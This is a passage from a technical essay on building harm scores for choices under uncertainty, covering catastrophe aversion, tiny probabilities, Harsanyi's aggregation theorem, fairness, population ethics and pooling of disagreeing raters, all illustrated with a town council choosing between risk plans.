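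Squaring the number of deaths makes each extra death count for more than the last. For plan C, the expected square is 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000. For plan B, it is the variance plus the square of the mean, 0.999 + 1 = 1.999. The score is still an average, so it satisfies independence, but the value of saving one person now depends on how many others die. The first death adds 1 to the score and the thousandth adds 1,999, which would be hard to justify when each is the loss of one life.

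A council that minimises the chance of any death has the opposite attitude. It prefers plan C because everyone will almost certainly survive, and it doesn't care how many people die if some don't survive.

Allais suggested starting with the average and adjusting it for the spread of the results, but this can favor a certain disaster over a small chance of the same disaster. Plan C has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 1,000 residents, so its expected deaths are 1 and its standard deviation is about 31.6 deaths. If we add 32 times the standard deviation to the expected deaths, Plan C scores about 1,012. Killing all 1,000 residents for certain has no spread and scores 1,000, so the council would prefer it to Plan C.

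### What people think about catastrophes

Some regulators build catastrophe aversion into their guidelines. Under Dutch guidance on hazardous sites, for example, an accident that kills ten times as many people is tolerable only if it is a hundred times less likely. The public may not share this aversion. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2017), Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed surveys and experiments and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

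Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem shows that the attitude can change with the wording. Most people risked losing every patient when the options were described in terms of deaths, but chose the certain option when the same options were described in terms of lives saved. The odds in that problem are very different from plan C's, but a survey that used only one wording would have found either strong catastrophe aversion or its opposite.

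People may also be reacting to something other than the number of deaths. Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1984 that an accident alarms the public when it suggests that worse may follow. A minor accident with an unfamiliar technology can then cause more concern than a train crash that kills dozens. If so, the council should improve its forecast of later accidents, not square the deaths from this one. (Someone who prefers plan C to plan A may also object to singling out one victim, which is a question of fairness.)

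### Risks to a person's own years

QALY calculations also average over outcomes, although most people are not neutral about risks to their years of life. Suppose a resident expects 40 healthy years and values a life at the square root of its healthy years. Plan B then has an expected value of 0.999 × √40 for her, which equals the value of a certain 39.92 years. The risk of death is therefore as bad for her as losing 0.08 of a year, whereas averaging the years gives a loss of 0.04. She will prefer a year of plan D's illness to this risk if the illness has a weight below 0.08. At the 2013 weight of 0.049, she prefers plan D, while plan B is better by the standard calculation.

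Turner and colleagues describe a recent framework that allows for this, called Generalized Risk-Adjusted Cost-Effectiveness (GRACE). It lets the value of a health gain vary with the patient's health beforehand, the severity of the untreated disease and the uncertainty of the result. It reduces to the conventional QALY when the old conditions hold. Analysts who use it have to estimate people's attitudes to risk as well as their views about illness, and the two are hard to separate in survey answers.

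### Whether to weight small risks as people do

If people give small probabilities extra weight, a score that represents their views might do the same. Under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates for losses, a risk of 1 in 1,000 gets a weight of about 0.0084, so plan C would count as 8.4 deaths instead of one. But people also ignore some small risks completely.

Beckers and colleagues give the example of a company that must decide how fast its driverless cars will go. At the speed limit, each trip carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash. At 80 per cent of the limit, the risk halves, but the passenger arrives late. They set the utility of arriving on time at 1, arriving late at 0.9 and dying at −1,000,000. If we measure harm as utility lost relative to arriving on time, expected harm per trip is about 1 at the speed limit and about 0.6 at the lower speed (0.1 for lateness plus 0.5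 for the risk of death). The lower speed is better by this measure, but in the example most people still prefer the higher speed after hearing the figures. To match this preference, Beckers and colleagues give the risk of death a weight of zero. The harm is then 0 at the higher speed and 0.1 at the lower one, so the higher speed ranks as less harmful.

This may describe how people think about one trip, but the company is choosing for all of them. Over a million trips, driving slowly prevents half a death on average, which counts as 500,000 on this scale, and causes late arrivals that count as 100,000. A passenger who makes 50,000 trips in her life has a 4.9 per cent chance of dying in the fast cars and 2.5 per cent in the slow ones. A score that ignores the risk on each trip because it is small will leave out the deaths it causes over many trips.

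If we weight each case separately, the total also depends on how finely we divide the cases. Beckers and colleagues split the one-in-a-million risk into crashes that would have happened at either speed and crashes that happen only at full speed, each with half the probability. Applying the 1992 function to each half and adding the results makes the risk count about 24 per cent more than applying it to the whole, although the danger is the same. Buchak's method avoids this because it applies r to the total chance of an outcome at least as good as a given level.

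Examples from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, discussed by Beckers and colleagues, are further evidence against a single weighting function. In one, five million people drive out to buy headache pills, each at a one-in-a-million risk of dying. In another, the same number face the same risk from a poisonous gas. People treat the familiar risk as negligible and the unfamiliar one as serious. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, which caused a net increase in deaths. We would therefore leave human probability weighting out of the score. If a risk frightens people, that fear is itself a harm, and the council can list it as an outcome with its own probability and score.

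### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

An unweighted average has its own problem with small risks, because the choice of plan can depend on a probability that nobody can estimate to within a factor of 100. Suppose someone claims that plan D has a one-in-a-billion chance of starting a pandemic that kills all eight billion people on Earth. This adds eight expected deaths, eight times plan A's total. If the chance is really one in 100 billion, it adds only 0.08.

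*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that such cases are difficult to escape. In its story, a dying man holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange looks like a good deal. After 50,000 exchanges, the man dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working.

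Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of value under uncertainty must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory gives up any certain good for a chance, however tiny, of something vastly better. A timid theory sometimes refuses an arbitrarily large improvement because it is slightly less probable. A non-transitive theory says that each exchange in a series is an improvement but denies that the final option is better than the first. The same choice arises for harm. A reckless town council would accept years of suffering for the whole town to avoid a 1-in-10^21 chance of enough suffering elsewhere. A timid council would sometimes accept an arbitrarily large increase in the possible suffering in return for a slightly lower chance that it happens. Beckstead and Thomas think the case against timidity is even stronger for harm than for benefits, because extra years of suffering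 don't seem to become less bad as they add up.

The usual way to avoid recklessness is to give harm an upper limit, which is meant to make the council sensible about remote risks but can also make it gamble with millions of lives. Suppose a disaster with n deaths scores 1 − e^(−n/1000), which can never exceed 1. The certain loss of 10,000 people scores 0.99995, while a 99 per cent chance of ten million deaths, with no deaths otherwise, scores 0.99, so the council would prefer the gamble. Buchak's theory doesn't help, because a risk function changes the weight of a tiny probability but a large enough harm can still outweigh everything else.

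A limit also, strangely, makes the amount that local deaths add to the score depend on distant events. If 10,000 people have already died in another country and the score counts them, 1,000 deaths in the town add about 1/22,000 as much as they would otherwise. Leaving out the earlier deaths solves this case, but then someone has to decide where and when to start counting.

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts recklessness because of problems like these. His example is a donor with $2,000, who can either prevent one death from malaria or fund research with a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Most people find choosing the research absurd, as Wilkinson did at first. But he argues that anyone who avoids such choices altogether must let her rankings depend on remote events that she can't affect, even events in ancient Egypt. He also doubts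 that we should put much trust in our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance.

A simpler proposal is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below a threshold, such as one in a million. Its flaw is that the result depends on how we list the outcomes. If we list Plan B's outcomes by the number of deaths, exactly two deaths has a probability of 18 per cent and counts in full. If we list them by who dies, each particular pair has a probability of about 1 in 2.7 million, so every outcome with two or more deaths drops out, and expected deaths fall from 1 to 0.37.

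Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version that ignores the most extreme results at each end of the distribution, except to break ties, so the way we list the outcomes makes no difference. But if the council ignores the worst 0.2 per cent of cases, plan C looks harmless. A tail measure would do the reverse, keeping those cases and ignoring most of the others.

The paper also argues against any timid rule. Its example starts with a programme that has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first change keeps that chance of success but raises the number saved to 10,000 in 99 out of 100 successful cases and lowers it to 999 in the other. That seems clearly better. Each later change multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After 1,000 changes in total, the programme has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. If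 every change was an improvement, the small loss of probability was worth accepting.

We don't think any of these answers works in every case. For ordinary decisions, the council can calculate expected harm with and without outcomes less likely than, say, one in a million. If the best plan is the same either way, the council doesn't need to choose between the answers. If the best plan changes, the council should require evidence for the tiny probability before basing the decision on it.

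### When there is no average to calculate

Some distributions have no finite expected harm. Suppose an outbreak kills 2 people with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds one expected death, so the sum grows without limit. This is a version of the St Petersburg paradox, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713.

With eight billion people on Earth, the total cannot exceed about 34 expected deaths. But a score that counts years of suffering, or future generations, may have no such limit. A developer who estimates the average by simulation would typically get around 10 deaths after a thousand runs and 20 after a million, so more runs would make the estimate larger without making it more accurate.

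If a score also counts benefits, the sum may have no value. In the Pasadena game, which the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek devised in 2004, gains and losses alternate so that the terms of the average are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, .... The terms add up to about 0.69 in that order, but rearranging them can give any total, so the game has no expected value. The Altadena game pays a dollar more in every case and is obviously better, but it has no expected value either. The philosopher Mark Colyvan's solution is to compare the two games case by case and average the differences, which here gives exactly one dollar. A council could do the same with two plans that share such a risk, provided that it can match up their outcomes.

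### Forecasts that are themselves uncertain

So far we have treated plan C's 1-in-1,000 risk as known. Suppose instead that one epidemiological model estimates it at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100. Plan C's expected deaths are then 0.1 under the first model and 10 under the second, so whether it is better than plan A depends on which model we use.

People tend to avoid uncertainty of this kind. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think fewer than 30 balls are black. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think more than 30 are. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, so these people also violate the sure-thing principle.

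One response is to keep the whole set of plausible distributions and judge each plan by its worst expected harm. Plan C then scores 10 and plan A scores 1. The result depends heavily on which models the council lets in, since a single alarming model can decide everything. A less extreme rule combines the best estimate with the worst one:

S = c × S(best estimate) + (1 − c) × S(worst case)

where c is the council's confidence in its best estimate. If the best estimate is 1 in 1,000 and c is 0.8, plan C scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. Another approach admits only models that reach a chosen standard of reliability, then uses the worst of those. Some philosophers would allow any plan that is best according to at least one admissible model, but this permits both A and C and leaves the council where it started.

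Disagreement between models at least warns the council. A single model that is confidently wrong doesn't. A world model is *well calibrated* if events to which it gives a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. If it isn't, the error in expected harm is

Σ [p̂(x) − p(x)] h(x)

where p̂ is the model's probability and p is the correct one. An error of one percentage point barely matters if the outcome is a mild cold. If the outcome is the death of the town, it changes the score by ten deaths. Switching to squared deaths would make the same error count for 10,000.

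Calibration is also hardest to check for rare events. If a developer tests 1,000 forecasts of a disaster and none comes true, the real rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Plan C could therefore be three times as bad as its score suggests without the test revealing it. Preference data can't reveal this error either, because the raters may have judged every outcome correctly.

### Asking people to compare whole forecasts

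If a score is meant to represent people's judgements about uncertain futures, we can test it by asking people to compare such futures. The usual method asks raters only about single outcomes and assumes that averaging their ratings, weighted by probability, gives people's judgement of the whole distribution. A survey could instead show plans B and C as 1,000 equally likely futures each, with no survivors in one of plan C's. The developers would record in advance which plan the score predicts people will choose. They should include pairs like Allais's, to test the sure-thing principle, and describe some plans in terms of deaths and others in terms of survivors.

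The test should allow for inconsistency in people's answers. In the European disability survey, people gave the same answer to a repeated question about 75 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and equally common on every question, even a score that captured their preferences perfectly would match only about 85 per cent of individual answers. A score that matches 80 per cent may therefore be good, but it has a systematic fault if most of its mistakes involve plans with a small chance of disaster.

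A developer could also skip the averaging and learn from these comparisons directly. Benavoli and colleagues describe learning a value for a whole action from people's choices, without requiring that value to be a sum of probabilities multiplied by values. The learned score can still take that form if the choices fit it, but it can also represent choices that don't. However, this mixes probability and value together again, so a better forecast of an epidemic would require a new score for the whole distribution.

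When people's choices differ from the calculated score, we first need to know why. Suppose residents would accept up to five certain deaths to avoid plan C, which has an expected death toll of only one. They may think that losing a whole town is worse than losing 1,000 people scattered across different places, because nobody is left to remember the dead or rebuild. We can test this by asking them to compare the two losses as if each were certain to happen. If they say that losing the town is as bad as 3,000 scattered deaths, its harm score should triple, which raises plan C's expected harm to three. Only the remaining gap, from three to five, reflects their attitude to risk.

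We would keep the average if that gap disappears when the survey describes the same plans in terms of survivors, or when someone explains that the small risks add up over many decisions. If people understand the explanation and still want extra protection against the worst case, the score should change, because an average would misrepresent their considered view. Buchak's risk function is a reasonable place to start, since developers can fit it to the survey answers without changing the harm scores of single outcomes. Choosing five certain deaths over plan C may be defensible, but developers would also have to tell the council that a country making the same choice in thousands of towns would almost certainly lose more people than one that followed the average.

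## Combining harms to different people

The table of plans adds up the healthy years that different residents lose, as if one person had lost them all. By this count, a year of mild illness for 1,000 people can be worse than one death. Many people would object that it matters who bears a harm and how many people share it. The best-known argument for adding harms across people is in the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He proved that anyone who accepts three fairly modest premises has to add them, though the proof leaves open how much each person's harm should count.

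### Harsanyi's theorem

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the premises for a fixed population. Each person's ranking of distributions, by how good or bad they are for her, must meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The overall ranking must meet them too. A principle called *ex ante Pareto* links the two levels: if one distribution is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. ("Ex ante" means judging people's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out, and "ex post" means judging their situations afterwards.) It follows that the overall harm score is a weighted sum:

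H = Σ aᵢ hᵢ

Here hᵢ is the harm to person i, on a scale derived from her ranking of gambles, and aᵢ is a positive weight.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with an example of dividing fruit between two people, Ann and Bob. The explanation works equally well with harms. Suppose Ann may fall ill and Bob may go deaf. We score the harm to each person from 0 (full health) to 1 (death), and the outcome for the pair from 0 (both healthy) to 1 (both die).

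1. Suppose the illness is as bad for Ann as a chance *a* of death. If nothing happens to Bob, ex ante Pareto makes the overall ranking agree with Ann's. Her illness alone therefore scores a × w, where w is the overall score of her death alone. In the same way, Bob's deafness alone scores b × v.
2. Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads harms both people and tails harms neither. In the other, heads harms only Ann and tails harms only Bob. Each person has the same 50 per cent chance of the same harm in both, so the two tosses are equally bad overall.
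3. The overall score of a toss is the average of its results. If x is the score of both harms together, then ½x = ½aw + ½bv, so x = aw + bv.

If a is 0.1, b is 0.3 and both weights are 0.5, the two harms together score 0.2. The argument depends mostly on the comparison of coin tosses, which treats a shared misfortune exactly like two separate ones. Someone who thinks it is better, or worse, for people to suffer together will reject that comparison.

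A score fitted to survey answers will rarely satisfy ex ante Pareto exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves a bound for small violations. If the overall score never favors one plan by more than ε when everyone in the town prefers another, then some weighted sum of the individual scores is within ε/2 of the overall score for every plan. The bound is not very useful if ε is large compared with the differences in score between plans, and it assumes that the overall and individual scores are all probability-weighted averages over outcomes.

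### Comparing one person's harm with another's

A council that gave Ann a weight of 0.9 and Bob a weight of 0.1 would satisfy all three premises. Greaves accepts that the theorem supports only a weighted sum. Equal weights require the further premise that swapping people's names makes no difference. They also require a common unit for comparing people, which choices between gambles don't provide.

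Health economists get a common scale by giving everyone the same anchors. This is more a decision to treat people equally than a measurement. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, thinks that real comparisons are possible, and uses a unit based on the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. With this unit, someone who can distinguish 100 levels between misery and bliss counts for twice as much as someone who can distinguish 50, and it isn't obvious why noticing finer differences should give someone more weight.

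The philosopher Jake Nebel points to a proposal by John Broome: when we judge that a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another, that judgement is itself the comparison of their well-being, not a conclusion drawn from one. Person trade-off surveys ask for such judgements, so they could supply the weights. But nobody could then use the resulting scale to check whether the judgements were right.

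The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection. They accept that we may have to add up the numbers that describe choices under risk, but see no reason to think that those numbers measure well-being. Suppose Ann has 20 healthy years left and Bob has 40, and the town can give either 20 more to Ann or 25 more to Bob. If well-being is proportional to healthy years, Bob gains more. But if both judge gambles by the square root of their years, Ann gains √40 − √20 = 1.85 on her von Neumann–Morgenstern scale and Bob gains √65 − √40 = 1.74 on his, so Harsanyi's sum with equal weights is larger if the years go to Ann.

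Harsanyi replied that Sen would use the same numbers to choose policies and merely refuse to call them welfare. Greaves admits that this misses Sen's point, but defends Harsanyi differently. She argues that before decision theory, people could say which of two lives was better for someone, but "well-being" had no settled meaning that determined how much better. Similarly, calling one cubic package "twice as big" as another could mean that it has twice the width or twice the volume. She concludes that Harsanyi was free to choose a precise meaning.

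If Greaves is right, the dispute is about words, but a council still has to choose which numbers to add. Ex ante Pareto is a reason to choose Harsanyi's numbers. In the last section, a resident who judged her life by the square root of its years preferred plan D to plan B at a disability weight of 0.049, although plan B loses fewer expected years. If all 1,000 residents are like her, a council that adds up years will choose plan B, which each of them considers worse for herself.

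### Equal risks and equal fates

Plans A, B and C each have one expected death, so an equally weighted sum scores them the same. Plan A puts the whole risk on one named resident. Plans B and C give everyone the same risk, and under plan C either everyone dies or no one does. Someone who wants equal risks will prefer B and C to A, while someone who wants equal outcomes will prefer C to the other two.

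In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued against Harsanyi by appealing to equal prospects. Suppose either Ann or Bob must die, and the two deaths are equally bad. Independence implies that tossing a coin to choose the victim is as bad as choosing Ann outright. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ann a fair chance. If he is right, the overall ranking should not satisfy independence, and Harsanyi's proof fails.

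One reply is to add the unfairness to the description of the outcome. Ann then suffers both death and unfair treatment if the council simply names her, so the toss is better and the score can still be an average. As with regret, this works only if someone limits what may count as a difference between outcomes. Diamond's view also has an awkward consequence. If the coin picks Ann, the council again faces her certain death. If it considers only the prospects from then on, it should toss again, and keep tossing no matter who loses. To avoid this, it has to take into account that Ann has already had her chance.

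The *ex ante* position applies a concern for equality to people's expected harms. If we square each resident's expected loss and add the squares, plan A scores 40² = 1,600, while plans B and C both score 1,000 × 0.04² = 1.6. The *ex post* position applies the concern to the harms within each possible outcome and then averages across outcomes, which can give B and C different scores.

Fleurbaey (2010), in *Assessing risky social situations*, defends a method of the second kind, called the *expected equally distributed equivalent*. For each outcome, we find the equal loss for everyone that would be as bad as the actual losses, then average these equal losses over the probabilities. If we measure the badness of unequal losses by their squares, one death in the town is as bad as every resident losing

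√(40² / 1,000) = 1.26 years

Plan A therefore scores 1.26. Plan B averages 0.98, and plan C scores only 0.001 × 40 = 0.04, because its disaster leaves nobody better off than anyone else. Plan D scores 0.049 at the 2013 weight, so the choice between C and D is the same as under expected harm. This fits Fleurbaey's description of the method as behaving like an ex ante one when risk creates no inequality. When the final pattern of losses is known in advance, the method behaves like an ex post one. Drawing lots for a single victim therefore also scores 1.26, and Diamond's complaint still applies.

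The method can also go against everyone's interests. A 3 per cent chance that the whole town dies scores 0.03 × 40 = 1.2, which is better than the score for drawing lots for one victim, even though it raises each resident's risk of death from 0.1 per cent to 3 per cent. We don't think avoiding the draw justifies 30 expected deaths instead of one. A defender can make a reasonable point about the one death, which is that the residents agree to the draw only because nobody knows who will lose, and the loser would object if she knew. A weaker aversion to inequality would reduce the conflict with the residents' interests but not remove it.

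Including people who have already died can also be a problem, because their losses can change how the method ranks plans for the living. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) shows that if the dead must not affect this ranking, the score must either be utilitarian or have a special multiplicative form. The multiplicative form allows any degree of inequality aversion, but only if individual utilities stay within certain limits.

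| Score | Prefers drawing lots to naming a victim | Prefers a shared fate when everyone's risk is the same | Satisfies independence | Satisfies ex ante Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Squares of expected losses | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | No | Yes | Yes | No |

No score can have "yes" in every column. Preferring the lottery violates independence, because the lottery is a mixture of equally bad plans. Preferring a shared fate violates ex ante Pareto, because each person's prospects are the same either way. We would keep the sum and add a procedural rule to draw lots when someone must be harmed and the possible victims would lose equally. In that case, drawing lots adds no expected harm.

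### Priority for the worse off

*Prioritarians* hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Their harm score has the form

H = −Σ g(uᵢ)

where uᵢ is person i's lifetime well-being and g is a function that rises more and more slowly. Suppose well-being is years of healthy life and g is the square root. A treatment can give ten more years to someone who would otherwise die at 25, or 15 more to someone who would otherwise die at 64. The first reduces H by √35 − √25 = 0.92 and the second by √79 − √64 = 0.89, so the younger patient gets the treatment despite gaining five fewer years.

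The same curve described Ann and Bob's attitudes to risk in the example above, but here it represents a moral judgement about whose gains matter more. An analyst who derives well-being from standard gambles and then applies g has used one curve for risk and another for priority, and should be able to defend each separately. Priority also differs from valuing equality itself, which can imply that making the best-off people worse off is good in one respect even if nobody gains.

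*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an objective for AI systems that uses a similar function. The objective is based on people's power to reach their possible goals, not their welfare. Being able to choose freely between two goals counts as one bit of power, and between four goals as two bits. At each moment, the system adds up −2^(−W) over everyone, where W is a person's power in bits. Taking away someone's last bit lowers the total by 0.5, and no gain to one other person who already has at least one bit can make up for it. Gains to several people can, however. If two other people each go from one bit to three, the total rises by 2 × (0.5 − 0.125) = 0.75, which is more than the loss.

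### Many small harms against one large one

Priority also makes plan D look much better than plan A. If we square each resident's loss, plan A scores 1,600 and plan D scores 1,000 × 0.049² = 2.4. But enough cases of illness can still outweigh the death. This takes about 820 people ill for the year with an unweighted sum and about 670,000 with squared losses.

Norcross's examples of the headache pills and the poisonous gas come from an argument about such trades that compares three events. One premature death seems worse than five million moderate headaches, or any other number of them. Five million headaches seem worse than five million one-in-a-million risks of death, because people happily take such a risk when they drive to a shop for pills. But five million of these risks seem worse than the single death, at least if the danger is the gas, so the ranking is circular.

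Beckers and colleagues answer that there is no circle, because people give the risk from driving much less weight than the equal risk from gas. This difference in weight may well explain the judgements, but it doesn't show that they are right. Five million such risks mean five expected deaths whatever the cause, and the chance that at least two people die is 96 per cent.

The answer also leaves the first judgement unexplained. Suppose a headache is as bad as losing 0.0001 of a healthy year, a little under an hour. Then 400,000 headaches add up to the 40 years lost in one death. A one-in-a-million risk of losing 40 years is an expected loss of only 0.00004 of a year, which is less than the headache, so driving to the shop is worth it. If all five million people drive, everyone's prospects improve, and ex ante Pareto implies that five million headaches are worse than the risks, which will probably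 kill several people. Anyone who accepts this has to accept that enough headaches can outweigh a death. We think this is the best argument for adding up small harms, but it depends on everyone sharing the risk, so it doesn't apply to plan A, where one named resident would die to spare others an illness.

*Limited aggregation* is an attempt to avoid that conclusion. Philosophers such as Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve hold that smaller harms can add up against a larger one only if they are close enough in size. On this view, many cases of paralysis might outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could. Suppose a harm counts only if it is at least a fifth as large as the largest harm on the other side. Suppose also that a death equals a loss of 40 healthy years, a lost leg 10 and a bad back 3.

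| The town can prevent either | or | What counts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lost leg | Five bad backs | 10 against 15 | The backs |
| One death and one lost leg | Another death and five bad backs | 50 against 40 | The death and the leg |

Adding one death to each side reverses the choice, because the rule counts bad backs against lost legs but not against deaths. The rule can also produce a cycle, which no harm score can represent. Preventing five lost legs (50 years) beats preventing one death, and preventing 20 bad backs (60 years) beats preventing five lost legs, but preventing the death beats preventing the 20 bad backs.

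Defenders can avoid the cycle by comparing each harm with the largest one that any available option would prevent. If the town can choose among all three, the bad backs don't count and it prevents the lost legs. If it can no longer prevent the death, it should switch to preventing the bad backs, even though it wasn't going to prevent the death. The town can follow this rule for a single decision, but it can't give each outcome a fixed number and reuse the numbers when its options change.

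### Harm concentrated on one group

Suppose a policy causes one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a city of 100,000. Beckers and colleagues point out that we would judge it differently if the victims all came from a poor minority than if they were random residents. They suggest listing the groups that a policy should not single out, and adding a fixed penalty α if the average harm to a listed group exceeds the city's average by more than β.

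The result depends on which groups are listed. If all 1,000 victims live in a district of 5,000 people, the district's average harm is 0.2, compared with 0.01 for the whole city. With β at 0.1, the policy gets the penalty if the district is listed. If the list includes only the surrounding borough of 20,000 people, the average is 0.05 and there is no penalty. Someone also has to think of the group in advance, and Beckers and colleagues note that it may be an ordinary neighbourhood beside a new motorway rather than a group defined by sex or ethnicity.

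Listing every small group would seem to solve this, and they mention including all groups of up to five people. They apply the idea to a hospital that could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. Billy counts as a group of one, so killing him gets the penalty. But the five patients are also a group of five. If their deaths count as harm, letting them die gets the same penalty, and the sum then favours killing Billy. (Beckers and colleagues also give another analysis that avoids this, in which everyone's current health is the default and letting the patients die harms nobody.)

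The penalty uses each person's expected harm, so if the list includes single residents, the penalty applies to plan A but not to plans B and C. This is what Diamond wanted, but it makes the score depend on what the forecaster knows. If a genetic test revealed who would die under plan B, the plan could get the penalty even though the same people would die with or without the test. We would show the council the expected harm to each group alongside the total, instead of hiding the judgement in α and β.

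### Futures with different numbers of people

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the same people exist whatever the council does. If the council's choices affect how many people are born, a score that only adds up lost healthy years wrongly favors preventing births. For example, if a typical person loses ten healthy years to illness over her life, each birth adds ten years of harm, and an empty town gets the best score. To avoid this, the score also has to count what is good in people's lives.

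The simplest score adds up everyone's lifetime well-being, with zero for a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. An average score divides this total by the number of people. A *critical-level* score subtracts a fixed amount c from each person's well-being before adding, so a new life improves the total only if its well-being is above c. In this table, c is 10 and higher numbers are better.

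| Future | Total | Average | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 80 | 80,000 | 80 | 70,000 |
| 100,000 people at 1 | 100,000 | 1 | −900,000 |
| 1,000 people at 80 and 1,000 more at 5 | 85,000 | 42.5 | 65,000 |
| 1,000 people at 80 and one more at −100 | 79,900 | 79.8 | 69,890 |

The total ranks 100,000 lives barely worth living above 1,000 excellent ones, which Parfit called the *Repugnant Conclusion*. The average and the critical level avoid this, but both would rank adding one person in torment above adding 1,000 people whose lives are worth living. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this the *Sadistic Conclusion*.

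The choice matters for plan C. One death may hardly affect how many people live in the town a century from now, but everyone's death might leave it empty. If the town would otherwise have had 10,000 future residents with 80 healthy years each, a total score adds 0.001 × 10,000 × 80 = 800 years to plan C's expected loss of 40. An average over the world's population would barely change.

A better formula can't solve the problem, because people want conflicting things from it. Suppose 1,000 people have a well-being of 80. Raising them all to 81 and adding 99,000 people at 1, whose lives are worth living, seems to make things no worse, since everyone who already existed gains. Then moving all 100,000 people to 2 seems better, since it raises both the total and the average and makes everyone equal. If both judgements are right and "better than" is transitive, a population of 100,000 people at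 2 is better than one of 1,000 people at 80. Arrhenius has proved a series of impossibility theorems that derive similar conflicts from weaker assumptions. One of them, from 2000, shows that no ranking of populations by well-being can avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion while also meeting a few modest conditions about equality, adding people and making everyone better off.

In 2018 the computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued that these theorems are a reason not to give a powerful AI system any fixed objective that ranks all outcomes. Such an objective must violate at least one condition that most people find compelling, and the system might act on that violation at a huge scale. He recommended explicitly uncertain objectives, such as ones that leave some pairs of outcomes unranked or assign probabilities to several possible rankings.

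The theorems apply to anyone who ranks all populations consistently, including a council, so they don't show a logical problem specific to machines. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, which removes the conflict for them. Eckersley's argument is stronger as a point about scale. A system that could affect how many people ever live might have to decide whether to replace 1,000 excellent lives with 100,000 poor ones, which a council choosing between plans A and D will never have to do. Uncertainty could give the system a reason to leave that decision to people, though it would not make the conditions compatible.

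## Combining raters who disagree

The last section treated the harm to each person as known. In practice, raters estimate it, and they are often not the people harmed and disagree about how bad the same outcome is. The standard method pools all the raters' comparisons and fits one scale to them, which treats disagreement as random error. This is reasonable if the raters share a view, but if their views differ, the pooled scale can put two outcomes in the wrong order.

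### A flood and a water shortage

Suppose the council must choose between a month of water rationing for everyone and a flood that cuts off the lower town for a month. Raters who live uphill slightly prefer the flood, but raters in the lower town dread it. These are their harm ratings from 0 to 10.

| | Flood | Rationing |
|---|---|---|
| Uphill raters (60%) | 2 | 3 |
| Lower-town raters (40%) | 9 | 3 |
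| Average | 4.8 | 3 |

Rationing does less harm on average. But if a survey asks each rater only which outcome is worse, 60 per cent will name rationing, and the Bradley–Terry model will give it a harm score ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than the flood's.

A lower-town resident gives the same answer whether she would rate the flood at 9 or at 4. If all lower-town residents rated it at 4, its average harm would be 2.8, and the flood would be the better choice. Both cases produce a 60/40 split, so no method can use these answers to tell the cases apart, however many people the council asks.

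Oddly, the pooled fit can get the order right when raters are careless. Suppose each person's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, using her own ratings. Uphill raters, with a gap of 1, name rationing only 73 per cent of the time, while lower-town raters, with a gap of 6, almost always name the flood. Overall, 44 per cent name rationing, and the pooled fit gets the order right. If the raters were more careful, so that the same gaps counted three times as much, 57 per cent would name rationing and the fit would get the order wrong again.

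Raters' errors give only some of the missing information about how strongly they prefer an option, because a gap six times as large moves a rater's answers only about twice as far from an even split. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example where that information isn't enough. If 70 per cent of people gain one unit from an option and 30 per cent lose M units, a model fitted to their pooled answers favours the option however large M is.

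Recruiting the wrong raters causes a separate error. If 90 per cent of them lived uphill, the flood's average rating would be 2.7, so it would be preferred even if every rating were accurate. The council can correct this by recording where raters live and giving the lower town its proper weight, but weighting can't recover how strongly raters prefer one outcome if they only answered yes or no.

### Why a pooled fit acts like a Borda count

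Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the pooled fit does when something the model can't see, such as who is answering, affects the answers. It ranks outcomes by their *Borda count*, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. For harm, the Borda count of x is

B(x) = average over the other outcomes y of P(x judged less bad than y)

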